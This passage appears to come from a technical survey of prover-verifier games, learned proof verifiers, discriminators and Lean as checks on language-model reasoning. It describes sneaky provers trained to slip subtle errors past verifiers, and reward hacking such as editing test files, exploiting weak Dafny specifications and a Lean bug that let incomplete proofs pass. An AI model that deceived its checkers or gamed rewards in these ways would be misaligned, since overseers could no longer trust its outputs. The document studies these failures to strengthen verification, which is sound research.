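with equality only if q(z) is 1/2 for every message. The prover therefore does best by sending messages that contain no information about the answer, and the verifier learns nothing. Anil and colleagues call this failure "flood-the-zone".

If the verifier commits first, it can adopt the rule of accepting only valid proofs. The prover can reduce its loss only by sending valid proofs of true claims, because nothing it sends will get a false claim accepted. The verifier then gets every answer right, so it has a reason to choose this rule. Anil and colleagues proved that the equilibria of this version are exactly the complete and sound protocols, as long as the verifier commits before it receives the claim. A verifier that already has the claim can commit to the right answer for it without learning to check anything.

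When the prover and verifier commit to their strategies at the same time, a complete and sound protocol is an equilibrium, but there are also bad equilibria. For example, the verifier may ignore all messages while the prover sends useless ones, and neither can gain by changing strategy alone.

*Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) shows that the match between equilibria and sound protocols depends on restricting the players' strategies. The paper recovers the match for a broader game by basing the losses on the worst case instead of the average. But neural network training usually minimises an average loss and may never reach an equilibrium, so neither theorem guarantees that a trained verifier is sound.

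Anil and colleagues therefore tested soundness directly. In one task, the verifier had to determine the colour of a small plus sign in an image but could process only part of the image. The prover sent it a message indicating where to look. After training, they froze the verifier and kept training the prover to fool it. The verifier's precision remained 100%, and was 99% when they optimised the messages directly to fool it. Another verifier, trained with a prover that was trained always to help it find the right answer, had zero precision in the same tests. Like CycleGAN's second network, it had learned to rely on a partner that shared its objective.

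High accuracy during training would not have revealed this difference, because such accuracy can also come from what Anil and colleagues call a "tell", a feature of the prover's messages that happens to correlate with the right answer.

### A helpful and a sneaky prover

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, applied the game to OpenAI's GPT-4 family of models. They wanted the prover's solutions to be legible, meaning easy for a person to check, and used a much smaller model as the verifier in place of a person. They used grade-school math problems from GSM8K and added about 100,000 synthetic examples. The prover trained on half of the problems and the verifier on the other half.

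Each round of training had three stages:

1. They trained a verifier on solutions from the original model and from the provers of all earlier rounds, half of them correct and half wrong. For each pair of a correct and a wrong solution to the same problem, the verifier learned to give the correct one a higher score.
2. They trained the prover against this verifier with reinforcement learning. The prover was a single model, and its prompt assigned it at random to a helpful role or a "sneaky" one. The sneaky prompt asked for a subtle flaw that would change the answer.
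3. They stopped when the sneaky prover's wrong solutions scored as high as the helpful prover's correct ones, then added the new solutions to the verifier's training data.

Both models started each round from their original weights, so only the growing collection of solutions carried over. Because that collection included both old and new errors, later verifiers were less likely to lose the ability to detect the early ones. By contrast, Pathak and Dufour's later image classifiers trained only on the newest fakes and missed almost all of the original ones.

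The prover's reward depended on V′, which is the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score for solutions to the same problem in the same role. An answer fits the helpful role if it is correct and the sneaky role if it is wrong.

| Verifier's score | Answer fits the role | Answer doesn't fit the role |
|---|---|---|
| Above average | V′ | −V′ |
| Average or below | −1 | −1 |

A wrong solution that scores 1.5 above average therefore earns 1.5 in the sneaky role and −1.5 in the helpful role.

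The helpful prover earns −1 for a correct but unconvincing solution. Kirchner and colleagues also tried a more obvious reward, which was the verifier's score if the answer fitted the role and −2 otherwise. With this reward, the sneaky prover did not consistently need more steps in later rounds. They suspect that the two roles quickly developed different styles, so the verifier could reject sneaky solutions by their style without learning much about mathematical errors.

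They trained a very small discriminator to separate helpful solutions from sneaky ones. Under the more obvious reward, it could easily tell them apart throughout training. Under the reward in the table, its accuracy was almost perfect by the end of the first round but close to chance in the last.

### How hard the verifiers were to fool

The sneaky prover needed more training steps to succeed in later rounds. This could have been a side effect of sharing weights with the helpful prover, so the team also trained separate provers only to deceive. For these attacks, they used the two rewards described above and a third, the verifier's score alone. These attacks also took longer against later verifiers.

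The size of the verifier made a large difference. The table gives the verifier's pretraining compute as a fraction of the prover's. Rounds are numbered from 0.

| Verifier's size relative to the prover | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 1/10,000 | Training was unstable and produced weak provers with hard-to-read solutions |
| 1/1,000 | Two of the three attacks still worked until round 4 |
| 1/100 | No attack worked within 8,000 steps after round 0 |
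| Equal | The verifier did not become more robust, and the prover was accurate but hard to read |

Kirchner and colleagues suggest that the smallest verifier may have been unable to check the solutions at all. When the verifier was as large as the prover, its mistakes may have been easier for the sneaky prover to predict. They can't rule out poor training settings, which is a serious possibility because they tuned the mix of old and new solutions only for the verifier 1/1,000 the prover's size. The experiment shows that the size gap matters in this setup, but it doesn't establish a best ratio for other models or tasks.

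Surviving 8,000 steps does not prove soundness either, because a longer or different kind of attack might have succeeded. The team describes its tests as far from complete.

They also gave each verifier sets of up to 2,560 solutions, half correct and half wrong, and checked whether its top choice was correct. Later verifiers picked a correct solution more often. Fixing the share of correct solutions removes the advantage a verifier would get from a more accurate prover. But each verifier judged solutions from the prover from its own training round, so clearer solutions may explain some of the gain.

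The errors that still fooled the verifier became subtler. In one problem from OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so the father is 45. In round 1, the sneaky prover wrote that 5 × 9 is 36. In round 3, it made Shawna five times as old as Aliya and reached 75 with no arithmetic mistakes. A reader can find the first error by checking the multiplication, but has to compare the solution with the question to find the second.

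GPT-4's ratings of short portions of the sneaky solutions changed in a similar way. The average rating rose over the rounds, while the lowest rating in each solution stayed very low. The later solutions were mostly sound, with the flaw confined to a small part.

### Rewarding only persuasion

Kirchner and colleagues tried a simpler variant they call iterative Goodharting, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. The prover had no assigned role, and its only reward was the verifier's score. The team trained it until fewer than 20% of its solutions were correct. They then added correct and wrong solutions from the whole training run to the verifier's training data and started again.

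This is ordinary reward hacking followed by a repair, repeated several times. The prover generally took longer to collapse in later rounds, although this trend reversed somewhat with the verifier that was 1/1,000 of the prover's size. Verifiers between about 1/300 and 1/100 of the prover's size benefited most.

The added robustness did not always carry over to other attacks. When the team trained provers specifically to be wrong and convincing, the provers only sometimes needed more steps to fool the repaired verifiers. A verifier trained to reject the errors from one training method may therefore still accept those from another. Kirchner and colleagues conclude that the variant makes verifiers somewhat sounder, but they found no good evidence that it makes solutions easier for people to check.

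### Tests on people

In the main human study, 75 people had 45 seconds to judge each solution, without a calculator or scratch paper. They saw equal numbers of correct and wrong solutions from each model. After excluding four participants whose judgments were no better than chance, the team had almost 16,000 judgments.

Some of the solutions came from a prover trained only to get the right answer. As its training continued, it began to solve each problem in several ways within one response, and its text later became largely unintelligible even when the answer was right. According to OpenAI, people took longer to check these highly optimised solutions and made nearly twice as many errors as they did on less optimised ones. People's accuracy fell most on problems that the prover could not reliably solve, where a human check would be most useful.

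People judged the helpful prover's solutions, by contrast, more accurately and more quickly in later rounds. By the end, its solutions were as easy to judge as the original model's, and more of them were correct. This is good evidence that training against a small verifier can make ordinary solutions easier for people to check, at least for school mathematics under time pressure.

The evidence on deliberately deceptive solutions is much weaker. The wrong solutions in the main study were failed attempts by provers meant to give correct ones. Only an earlier pilot with ten participants included sneaky solutions. The participants spent up to a minute on each solution and saw the rounds in order over a month. Their accuracy on sneaky solutions was fairly high but fell in later rounds.

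Kirchner and colleagues call the pilot potentially flawed because participants may have learned or become tired. Practice would have raised accuracy over the month and fatigue would have lowered it, so fatigue could explain some or all of the decline. The abstract reports the decline without this caveat. The finding that iterative Goodharting made no significant difference to human accuracy comes from the same pilot.

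If the decline is real, errors that fool a small verifier would also tend to fool people. That would make the verifier a better stand-in for a person, but it would also mean the game trains the sneaky prover to deceive people, even though no person took part in the training.

### The accuracy cost of checkable answers

Training the helpful prover raised accuracy only about half as much as training for correct answers alone. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, report accuracies of about 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for training on correctness alone.

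The comparison may exaggerate how much accuracy the prover loses when it is trained to write readable solutions. The prover had to use the same text to work out the problem and to explain the solution to the verifier, and a model may solve problems better if its working can be messy. The team could also have stopped the correctness-only training earlier, when the solutions were less accurate but more readable, but they knew of no principled way to choose when to stop.

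More recent models show a weak relationship of the same kind. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) collected about 84,000 pieces of written reasoning from 12 open models. They gave the first part of each to a much weaker model and recorded how often that model then reached the right answer. More accurate models tended to write reasoning that was less useful to the weaker ones (correlation −0.39).

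There were clear exceptions. GPT-OSS-120B had the highest accuracy but ranked eleventh for usefulness, while Kimi-K2-Thinking ranked third for accuracy and first for usefulness, so high accuracy evidently doesn't rule out useful reasoning. The measure also differs from the one in the human study, because it tests whether reasoning helps a weak model finish a problem, not whether it helps in finding an error.

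### Separating solving from explaining

Training a model to make its solutions easy to check can lower its accuracy, a loss called the legibility tax. Kim and Lee tried to avoid this loss by using two models. They first trained a solver only for correct answers and froze it. A second model, the translator, then rewrote the solver's output in a form that a small verifier could check.

The translator had two roles. In the faithful role, it had to keep the solver's final answer. In the sneaky role, it received the correct answer and had to argue convincingly for a different one. With the correct answer, it could pick a wrong one without solving the problem. The verifier trained on the output of both roles, including output from earlier rounds.

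The solver and translator were versions of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, and the verifier had 1.5 billion. These were the accuracies on 1,024 test problems:

| System | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original model | 9.6% |
| Trained solver | 57.0% |
| Solver and faithful translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so the combined system lost almost no accuracy. This result is less impressive because the translator's prompt contained the answer it had to give. The comparison with the ordinary game is also uncertain, because Kim and Lee had to reproduce that game with different models and settings. They note that their prover had no room to reason before writing its proof, which may explain much of its low accuracy.

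There is little evidence on the more important question of whether the translations are easier to check. Kim and Lee did no tests with people. The sneaky translator needed more steps in the second round than in the first, which suggests that the verifier had become more robust.

One of their sample problems gives reason for doubt. A library lends 42 books one day and three times as many the next, and the task is to find the total. After eight rounds of training, the faithful translator calculated 3 × 42 = 126 and then gave the answer as 168, without writing out the addition. The sneaky translator also calculated 126 but gave that as the answer. Both solutions show only the multiplication, so a reader has to work out the missing step to tell which is right. Before this training, the faithful translator's solution was wordier but included the addition.

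Another problem is that the solver was wrong on 43% of the test problems, and a faithful translator then has to write a clear explanation of a wrong answer. The reward only partly discourages making such an explanation convincing. Kim and Lee standardised the verifier's scores within each group of four translations, so no score could be more than about 1.7 standard deviations above average. When the solver was wrong, a translation that scored above average earned minus its score, and any other translation earned −2. Even the most convincing explanation of a wrong answer therefore earned more than an unconvincing one. The verifier has to catch these explanations as well as the sneaky ones, and without a human study it is unclear whether people could.

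### Harder tasks and stronger attackers

All of these games need ground truth during training, so that developers can label solutions for the verifier and tell whether a sneaky prover has succeeded. School mathematics has short answers that a program can check, but research questions and policy advice usually don't. Kirchner and colleagues hope that legibility learned in areas with labels will carry over to areas without them, but they trained on only one dataset and did not test this.

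Finding errors in individual steps requires even more detailed labels. In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025), a generator alters one step of a correct solution. It earns 1 if the new step is wrong and the verifier accepts it, 0 if the verifier catches the error, and −1 if the step is still correct. A program checks whether the step is correct by comparing its wording, numbers and operations with a reference solution. This avoids human labelling, but it requires a reference solution for every problem and could mark a valid alternative step as wrong.

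The resulting verifier helped choose steps while another model solved problems. Juneja and colleagues report an average gain of 3.4 percentage points over the best competing verifier, but the scores for the four solvers in their main comparison give an average gain of about 2.3 points. The solver drew at most five samples per step, so this test put little pressure on the verifier.

Checking computer programs is closer to practical use than checking school mathematics. Hammond and Adam-Day paired correct Python programs with copies into which a model had inserted a subtle bug, typically by changing about seven characters. GPT-4o was the prover and the smaller GPT-4o mini was the verifier. Every version of the game they tried gave somewhat higher accuracy than training the verifier alone. The largest improvements, of about 11%, came from versions in which the verifier could question one or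 two provers over several messages. In Kirchner and colleagues' game, by contrast, the verifier receives a finished solution and can't ask about a suspicious step.

The sneaky prover's strength also limits this method. Kirchner and colleagues define soundness only for provers from the same model family as the helpful one. This makes sense if the developer uses the verifier only on that family's outputs. But a verifier that withstands today's sneaky prover may not withstand a more capable model, which could find errors that the training never uncovered.

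Prompting a model to deceive a verifier is a weaker test than training it to do so. In two stress tests, Zhang and colleagues told a model to defend wrong answers, and a second model acting as verifier rejected most of the defences. A prover trained against that verifier might succeed far more often, because it could learn which errors the verifier misses.

Training against a stronger attacker would test the verifier better, but it would also leave the developer with a model that is better at deceiving. Hammond and Adam-Day warn that training powerful models to be persuasive, even if only to other models, could lead to the manipulation of people. Kirchner and colleagues suggest using the sneaky prover to produce flawed solutions for training models that criticise others' work. Developers can also improve a verifier without a deceptive prover, by training it on the mistakes a generator makes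 while trying to be correct.

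## Proof verifiers and discriminators trained alongside a language model

In November 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeekMath-V2, a language model that Shao and colleagues trained to write and check mathematical proofs in ordinary language without using a deceptive prover. Comparing final answers can't establish whether such proofs are sound, because many have no final answer and flawed reasoning can still reach a right one. The researchers trained a verifier to judge proofs, trained a generator against it, and used the generator's new proofs to improve the verifier.

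### Right scores for invented reasons

Shao and colleagues collected 17,503 proof problems, mainly from olympiads and team selection tests. An earlier DeepSeek model wrote the proofs, and mathematicians scored a random sample of them. They gave 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to a sound proof with minor errors or omitted details, and 0 to a proof with a fatal error or gap.

The verifier writes an analysis that lists any flaws and ends with a score, s′. If s is the mathematician's score, the verifier's first reward was

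R_score = 1 − |s′ − s|

as long as the response followed the required format. The right score earned 1, and a score one level off earned 0.5.

A verifier can earn this reward in full without finding the real error. Suppose a proof divides by a quantity that could be zero, and the mathematician scored it 0. A verifier that misses the division but marks a valid inequality as an error can also score the proof 0 and get the full reward. Training then reinforces the false objection as strongly as it would have reinforced the correct one. Anyone who used the verifier's analysis to repair the proof would change the wrong step.

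Verifiers often reach the right verdict for the wrong reasons. For *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026), experts with doctoral-level training annotated 888 model-written proofs of university mathematics. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, rejected 73% of the invalid proofs. Counting only rejections whose analysis agreed well enough with the experts', the figure falls to 55%. About a quarter of its correct rejections therefore rested on wrong or incomplete reasons.

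To close the loophole, Shao and colleagues added a meta-verifier, a model that judges the verifier's analysis. Mathematicians scored a set of analyses on whether the flaws were real and justified the score, and the meta-verifier learned to predict these ratings. The verifier's reward then became

R_V = R_format · R_score · R_meta

where R_format is 1 if the response has the required format and 0 otherwise, and R_meta is the meta-verifier's rating. Because the terms are multiplied, a verifier that gives the right score but invents its reasons can lose the whole reward.

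The average rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96 on held-out proofs, and the accuracy of its scores stayed the same. But the meta-verifier gave these ratings, and the verifier had just been trained to raise them. The rise could come from better analyses or from analyses that exploit the meta-verifier's errors. Mathematicians would have to rate the new analyses to tell these apart.

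Kong and colleagues provide more independent evidence that rewarding a verifier's reasons helps. They trained one verifier by rewarding only its verdict and another by also rewarding the quality of its analysis, then compared both with the experts' verdicts. The first rejected 67% of invalid proofs and the second 72%, while both accepted about 66% of valid ones. The test had only 94 proofs, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. Their meta-verifier's task was also easier than that of DeepSeek's, because it could compare each analysis with one written by an expert.

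### A generator that grades its own proof

At first, the generator's reward was simply the verifier's score for its proof. Shao and colleagues then noticed that when they asked the generator to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to declare the proof correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. They therefore trained it to do both. The reward, for responses in the right format, was

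R = 0.76·s + 0.24·(1 − |s′ − s|)·m

Here s is the verifier's score for the proof, s′ is the score the generator gives itself, and m is the rating of the generator's self-assessment as an analysis. If m is 1, the possible rewards include these:

| Verifier's score for the proof | Generator's score for itself | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
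| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

The generator gets some reward for a failed proof if it reports the failure, but none if it reports success. Correct proofs get far more reward, so the generator does best by finding and fixing flaws before it finishes.

However, s is the verifier's score, which can be wrong. If the verifier misses a certain kind of flaw, a proof with that flaw and a confident self-assessment can earn the full 1.00. The second term rewards the generator for predicting the verifier's verdict, so it also rewards the generator for missing the same flaws.

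### Replacing the human labels

As the generator improved, its errors became harder to find, and the verifier needed new labelled proofs to keep up. Labelling by hand became slow. Shao and colleagues first gave the mathematicians several of the verifier's analyses to review, then automated the process:

1. The verifier analyses each new proof n times.
2. For every analysis that reports a flaw, the system runs m meta-verifications and keeps the analysis if a majority confirm it. (Here m is a number of checks.)
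3. If at least k confirmed analyses give the lowest score that any analysis gave, the proof gets that score as its label.
4. If no analysis reports a flaw that survives meta-verification, the proof gets a label of 1.
5. The system discards the remaining proofs or sends them to mathematicians.

In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely. Shao and colleagues report that its labels agreed well with expert judgment in quality checks, but they don't give a rate of agreement.

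The procedure relies on the fact that confirming a flaw someone has pointed out is easier than finding it, and that many attempts will probably find a flaw that one attempt would usually miss. If a single analysis has a 5% chance of finding a flaw, 64 independent analyses have a 96% chance. The verifier can therefore learn to find in one attempt flaws that used to take it many.

If the verifier always misses a flaw in a proof, all n analyses pass the proof, the system labels it 1, and the next verifier trains on that label. Automatic labelling can therefore make the verifier more consistent at detecting flaws it sometimes catches, but it also trains the next verifier to accept flaws that the current one always misses. Correcting this requires labels from outside the system.

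### Results from experts and from the system's own verifier

The headline results came from a large search in which a single model, the final generator, wrote and checked every proof. For each problem, the model wrote 64 proofs and analysed each one 64 times, for a total of 4,096 analyses before any revision. The search then took the 64 proofs with the highest average scores, paired each with eight analyses, preferably ones that reported flaws, and had the model write a revised proof for every proof-analysis pair. It repeated this until a proof passed all 64 checks, for at most 16 rounds.

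Mathematicians then graded the highest-scoring proofs:

| Competition | Result |
|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) 2025 | 5 of 6 problems solved |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6 solved, partial credit on another |
| Putnam 2024, for North American undergraduates | 118 of 120 points; the best human score was 90 |

These grades are good evidence that the proofs were correct, since the model had no influence on the graders, but expert graders can still make mistakes. In *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) examined 20 olympiad proofs that human graders had marked correct and GPT-5 had rejected. They judged that GPT-5 had found a critical error in nine, a minor error in another nine, and no real error in two. They had also developed the checking method under test, so they had an interest in the result.

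DeepSeek's other results are much weaker evidence because the system's own verifier graded them. On 91 problems from DeepSeek's collection, DeepSeekMath-V2 outperformed GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all five subject areas, according to a majority vote of eight analyses by the final verifier. The comparison favours DeepSeekMath-V2 because it had trained to satisfy versions of this verifier and the other two models had not. The same verifier graded an experiment on 31 shortlisted olympiad problems, in which proofs improved as the model revised them up to seven times. Some of that improvement may come from removing only the flaws this verifier can detect.

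### What 64 passed checks prove

Shao and colleagues treat a proof that passes all 64 checks as very likely correct. If the checks were independent, a flaw that each check catches with probability c would survive them all with probability

(1 − c)⁶⁴

If each check independently has a chance c of catching a flaw, the chance that the flaw survives 64 checks is about 0.1% when c is 10%, 4% when c is 5%, 53% when c is 1%, and 100% when c is zero. Passing all 64 checks is therefore almost no evidence against flaws that the model hardly ever notices, even though it is strong evidence against flaws that the model often notices.

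The search makes this worse because it keeps producing proofs until one passes. If each check has a 5% chance of catching the flaw in a proof, about four out of 100 flawed proofs would pass all 64 checks. Best-of-n selection has the same problem, though the verifier here is stricter.

In Kong and colleagues' tests, repeated checks by the same model appear to be far from independent. A single pass of their trained verifier accepted 23% of invalid proofs. Eight independent passes would all have accepted an invalid proof less than once in 100,000 cases, but all eight did so for 15% of invalid proofs. A single pass accepted 81% of valid proofs, so eight independent passes would have unanimously accepted only 19%, but they accepted 79%. Most errors must therefore depend on the particular proof, and repeating the check does little to remove them.

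Checking a proof repeatedly still helps a little if a single reported flaw is enough to reject it. Huang, Tang and colleagues found that this rule worked better than majority voting, and that its benefit grew with the number of passes. Majority voting barely improved error detection because most passes miss a subtle flaw.

Gemini 3 Pro Preview also attempted the IMO 2025 problems, and its proofs were graded by hand. Its direct answers scored 13 of 42 points. When the model revised its proofs using 12 of its own checks per round, the total rose to 17, at about ten times the cost. One final proof still earned only 2 of 7 points. Another procedure checked the whole proof, then its halves, then smaller parts, and reached 22 points at a lower cost than the 12 repeated checks. Six problems are too few for a precise comparison, but directing each check to a different part of the proof seems to reveal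 more than repeating the same check.

There is also reason to doubt a verifier that shares weights with its generator. Lu and colleagues found that verifiers accepted more wrong answers when their own solutions resembled the generator's. In the two Qwen model families where they could compare versions before and after reasoning training, the training also made models more likely to accept their own wrong answers. They suggest that reasoning models already check their work while solving, so a separate check by the same model adds little. DeepSeekMath-V2 also learns to check its work before it submits a proof, so the flaws that remain are likely to be ones it is bad at finding.

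A model can be good at writing proofs but still unreliable at checking them. Kong and colleagues report that GPT-5.5 made relatively few reasoning errors in its own proofs but missed many such errors when it judged other models' proofs.

The expert grades support the 64 checks to some extent. DeepSeekMath-V2 fully solved 20 problems in the three competitions, and each had a proof that passed all 64 checks. On the other problems, the model typically identified real flaws in its own proofs. But even if no wrong proof passed, a sample of 20 correct proofs would be compatible with up to about 14% of passing proofs being wrong, at 95% confidence. That rate could also be higher on research problems, where fewer of the candidate proofs are correct.

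A small amount of evidence comes from research mathematics. *QED* (2026) describes a system that writes proofs for open problems, with GPT-5.5 as the verifier in one configuration. The verifier accepted 17 of 214 candidate proofs. Specialists confirmed all 17, which is encouraging given that most candidates failed. With so few accepted proofs, though, the true share of wrong proofs among those the verifier accepts could be as high as about 16%.

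### A discriminator that scores slices of reasoning

DeepSeekMath-V2's checker is a verifier in the strict sense because it learns from labels of correctness. Other developers have returned to the GAN's discriminator. In *Generative Adversarial Reasoner*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2025) trained a discriminator together with a language model that solves mathematics problems.

They split each written solution into slices of roughly 320 tokens, because a model judges a short passage more reliably than a chain of thousands of tokens. The discriminator gives each slice a verdict of 1 (sound) or 0 (unsound). The generator's reward is

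R_generator = R_match + R_slices

where R_match is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 otherwise, and R_slices is the share of slices that the discriminator accepts. Even when every attempt at a problem fails, R_slices can still favour the attempts with better reasoning.

The discriminator trains at the same time, on the reward

R_discriminator = R_GAN + 0.5·R_align

The first term is the original GAN objective, applied to slices from reference solutions and from the generator. The second term measures how often the verdict on a slice agrees with whether the final answer was right.

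The two terms can conflict. When the generator writes a sound slice that leads to a right answer, R_GAN rewards the discriminator for a low score because the generator wrote the slice, while R_align rewards it for a high one. R_align is also a noisy measure of soundness. It penalises the discriminator for accepting a sound slice when a later error makes the final answer wrong, and for rejecting a faulty slice when the final answer is still right.

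On AIME 2024, a 7-billion-parameter model improved from 54.0% to 61.3%, and an 8-billion-parameter model from 43.7% to 53.7%. Only part of this gain comes from the discriminator. The 7-billion-parameter model had these results under different kinds of training:

| Training | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| None beyond the starting model | 54.0% |
| Reinforcement learning on final answers only | 56.3% |
| With a fixed slice discriminator | 58.6% |
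| With a discriminator trained jointly | 61.3% |

Ordinary reinforcement learning accounts for 2.3 of the 7.3 points, a fixed discriminator adds 2.3, and joint training adds 2.7. The competition has 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points. Liu and colleagues averaged over three training runs and ten attempts per run, which reduces random variation but doesn't make the set of problems larger.

Liu and colleagues limited the training time the discriminator added by having it give its verdict before its full explanation and cutting off its response at 128 tokens. Training then took 19 hours, compared with 43 without the cut-off and 16 without any discriminator.

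The gain in accuracy is evidence of progress because the discriminator doesn't decide whether a final answer is right, but the gain doesn't show that the reasoning became sounder. The generator could hack its reward, since a wrong answer earns 1 if the discriminator accepts every slice of the reasoning, the same as a right answer with every slice rejected. Liu and colleagues recognise that the discriminator could drift towards approving everything while the generator learns to write plausible but shallow steps. They rely on joint training to prevent this, but experts could test directly whether it does by labelling slices from the final generator.

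A separate experiment shows most clearly that the GAN term teaches a generator to resemble its target, which is different from teaching it to reason correctly. Liu and colleagues trained the discriminator to tell reasoning by Google's Gemini from reasoning by a DeepSeek model, then used it to train a generator that had never been given Gemini's reasoning. Human experts could tell the generator's reasoning from Gemini's 82.3% of the time before this training and 55.9% of the time afterwards, which is close to guessing.

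### A verifier multiplied by a discriminator

*Right in the Right Way* (July 2026) describes a system that keeps the two judgments separate. A verifier decides whether an output is correct, and a discriminator estimates whether a person wrote it. The reward is the product

R = pass · D(φ(y))

where pass is 1 if the verifier accepts output y and 0 if it doesn't, D is the discriminator's estimated probability that the output is a human demonstration, and φ selects the features that the discriminator may use. For stories, φ produces a short description of plot, style and tone. An output that fails the verifier earns nothing, however human it looks, so the discriminator trains only on outputs that pass.

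The team first tried this on repairing faulty Python programs. Accuracy rose from 50% to 65%, about as much as with the verifier alone. But the model trained with only the verifier tended to rewrite whole programs, while the one also trained with a discriminator made small changes like those of human programmers. Training with only the discriminator also produced small changes but didn't improve accuracy, because the discriminator had learned to recognize repairs that look human, not repairs that work.

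In story writing, the "verifier" was a language model that compared each story with a human one, so it measured preference rather than correctness. As measured by a different judge in the final test, the model's win rate rose from 2% to 22%. Training without the discriminator gave a slightly higher win rate, but more than half of those stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of human stories.

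The test most relevant to reward hacking used Countdown-Code, the arithmetic task in which a model can pass by editing the test file. The demonstrations came from OpenAI's o4-mini, which cheated in 10% of them. With the verifier alone, the hacking rate ended above 96%, even when the team added a KL penalty. With the discriminator, the rate was 1%, and true accuracy rose from 20% to 60%. The team measured hacking and true accuracy with the unedited test, which the reward did not use.

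The density-ratio formula for an ideal discriminator explains why this can work even with imperfect demonstrations. Suppose 90% of the model's passing outputs cheat, compared with 10% of the demonstrations. If the discriminator can recognise only whether an output cheats, it gives

D(cheating) = 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9) = 0.1

D(honest) = 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.9

An honest solution that passes therefore earns nine times as much as a cheating one. The penalty is greatest when cheating is most common, and it should disappear once the model cheats at the same rate as in the demonstrations. In the experiment, cheating rose briefly at about step 30 and then fell. It ended well below the 10% rate in the demonstrations, so the real discriminator did not behave exactly like the ideal one.

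Multiplying the two terms rather than adding them also matters. In the same example, suppose an honest attempt succeeds with probability q and the discriminator gives it 0.9 whether or not it succeeds. With a product, honest attempts get an average reward of 0.9q and cheating gets 0.1, so honest attempts do better once q exceeds 11%. With a sum, honest attempts average 0.9 + q and cheating gets 1.1, so q has to exceed 20%, which is about its value when the model started training. The team found that adding the terms worked much worse on Countdown-Code but made little difference in program repair.

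The team reports that engineering precautions reduced the instability in training but did not eliminate it. They trained the discriminator for 20 steps before the generator began to learn, updated it only when its accuracy on new outputs fell below 80%, and replayed old outputs so that it would not forget them. When they gave the discriminator full stories instead of short descriptions, it relied heavily on length, and the length of the generator's stories swung up and down.

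The method also needs demonstrations in which cheating is rare and a discriminator that can recognise cheating. An edited test file is easy to spot, but a wrong proof in the style of a good mathematician would be much harder, because the discriminator relies on differences from human work and might detect none in such a proof.

### A fixed checker

A proof assistant such as Lean avoids these problems by checking formal logic instead of judging prose. The author writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language, and Lean checks whether each step follows from the rules. If the software works correctly, it never accepts an invalid proof of the stated theorem, so f is zero. A persuasive style can't influence the result, and running the checker again on the same proof gives no new information. The checker also doesn't need to be retrained as generators improve.

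The main remaining risk is that the formal statement differs from what its author meant. Fermat's Last Theorem holds that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. A version covering only exponents divisible by 4 is also true but far easier to prove, and Lean would accept the proof without any warning that the statement omits most of the theorem.

Models rewarded for passing a verifier can learn to exploit gaps in the specification. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes models trained to write programs in Dafny, a language whose verifier checks programs against formal specifications. The verified reward rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but the models had learned to exploit weak specifications instead of writing the intended programs. For example, if the specification for a sorting program requires only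 that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The verifier is correct to accept that program, because the specification doesn't require the output to contain the same elements as the input.

A machine-checked proof from September 2026 shows how developers can limit this risk. Claude, Anthropic's language model, wrote a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days, using agents working in parallel. The proof is too long for anyone to realistically check by reading. According to DAPLab (2026), the Columbia University group whose members helped build the project's platform, it contains 29,500 intermediate theorems and 13 million lines of code, more than five times as much code as Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics.

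Nobody has to read the whole proof, because only a small part of it determines what it establishes. Anthropic explains that people wrote only the one-line statement of the goal, and the agents wrote, cross-checked and proved the intermediate statements. A badly chosen intermediate statement could waste effort, but it could not make the final theorem false, since Lean checks every step that leads to it. Anthropic also reports that a separate program matched the goal with Mathlib's own statement of the theorem, and that the proof assumes only Lean's three standard axioms. Limiting the assumptions matters because an author could otherwise add a convenient one and prove almost anything from it.

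Fermat's Last Theorem is an easy case for this kind of check because its statement needs only whole numbers, addition and powers. A statement in a newer field may depend on long chains of definitions, and an error in any of them could change its meaning.

The software itself can also have bugs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) demonstrated a bug that made Lean display a very short, bogus proof of the theorem as checked. The bug affected every stable version up to 4.33.1, and Lean's developers have since fixed it. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) describes an earlier bug in a tactic, a command that builds part of a proof automatically. Lean accepts an unproved step if it is marked with the word "sorry", but under some conditions the tactic failed to add the mark, so incomplete proofs appeared to pass. The paper describes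 this as a case of reward hacking and argues for auditing proofs at the level of Lean's kernel, the small core program that checks the finished proof.

Once developers fix a bug like this in a proof checker, they can run the corrected checker on all the old proofs to find out which ones depended on the bug. But a learned verifier that has been retrained on one exploit may still fail on similar ones.

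The larger practical limit is how much work it takes to translate ordinary mathematics into formal language. Huang, Tang and colleagues cite a formal system that needed, on average, hundreds of model calls and millions of tokens to solve one Putnam problem. Much of what people ask language models to write has no formal version.

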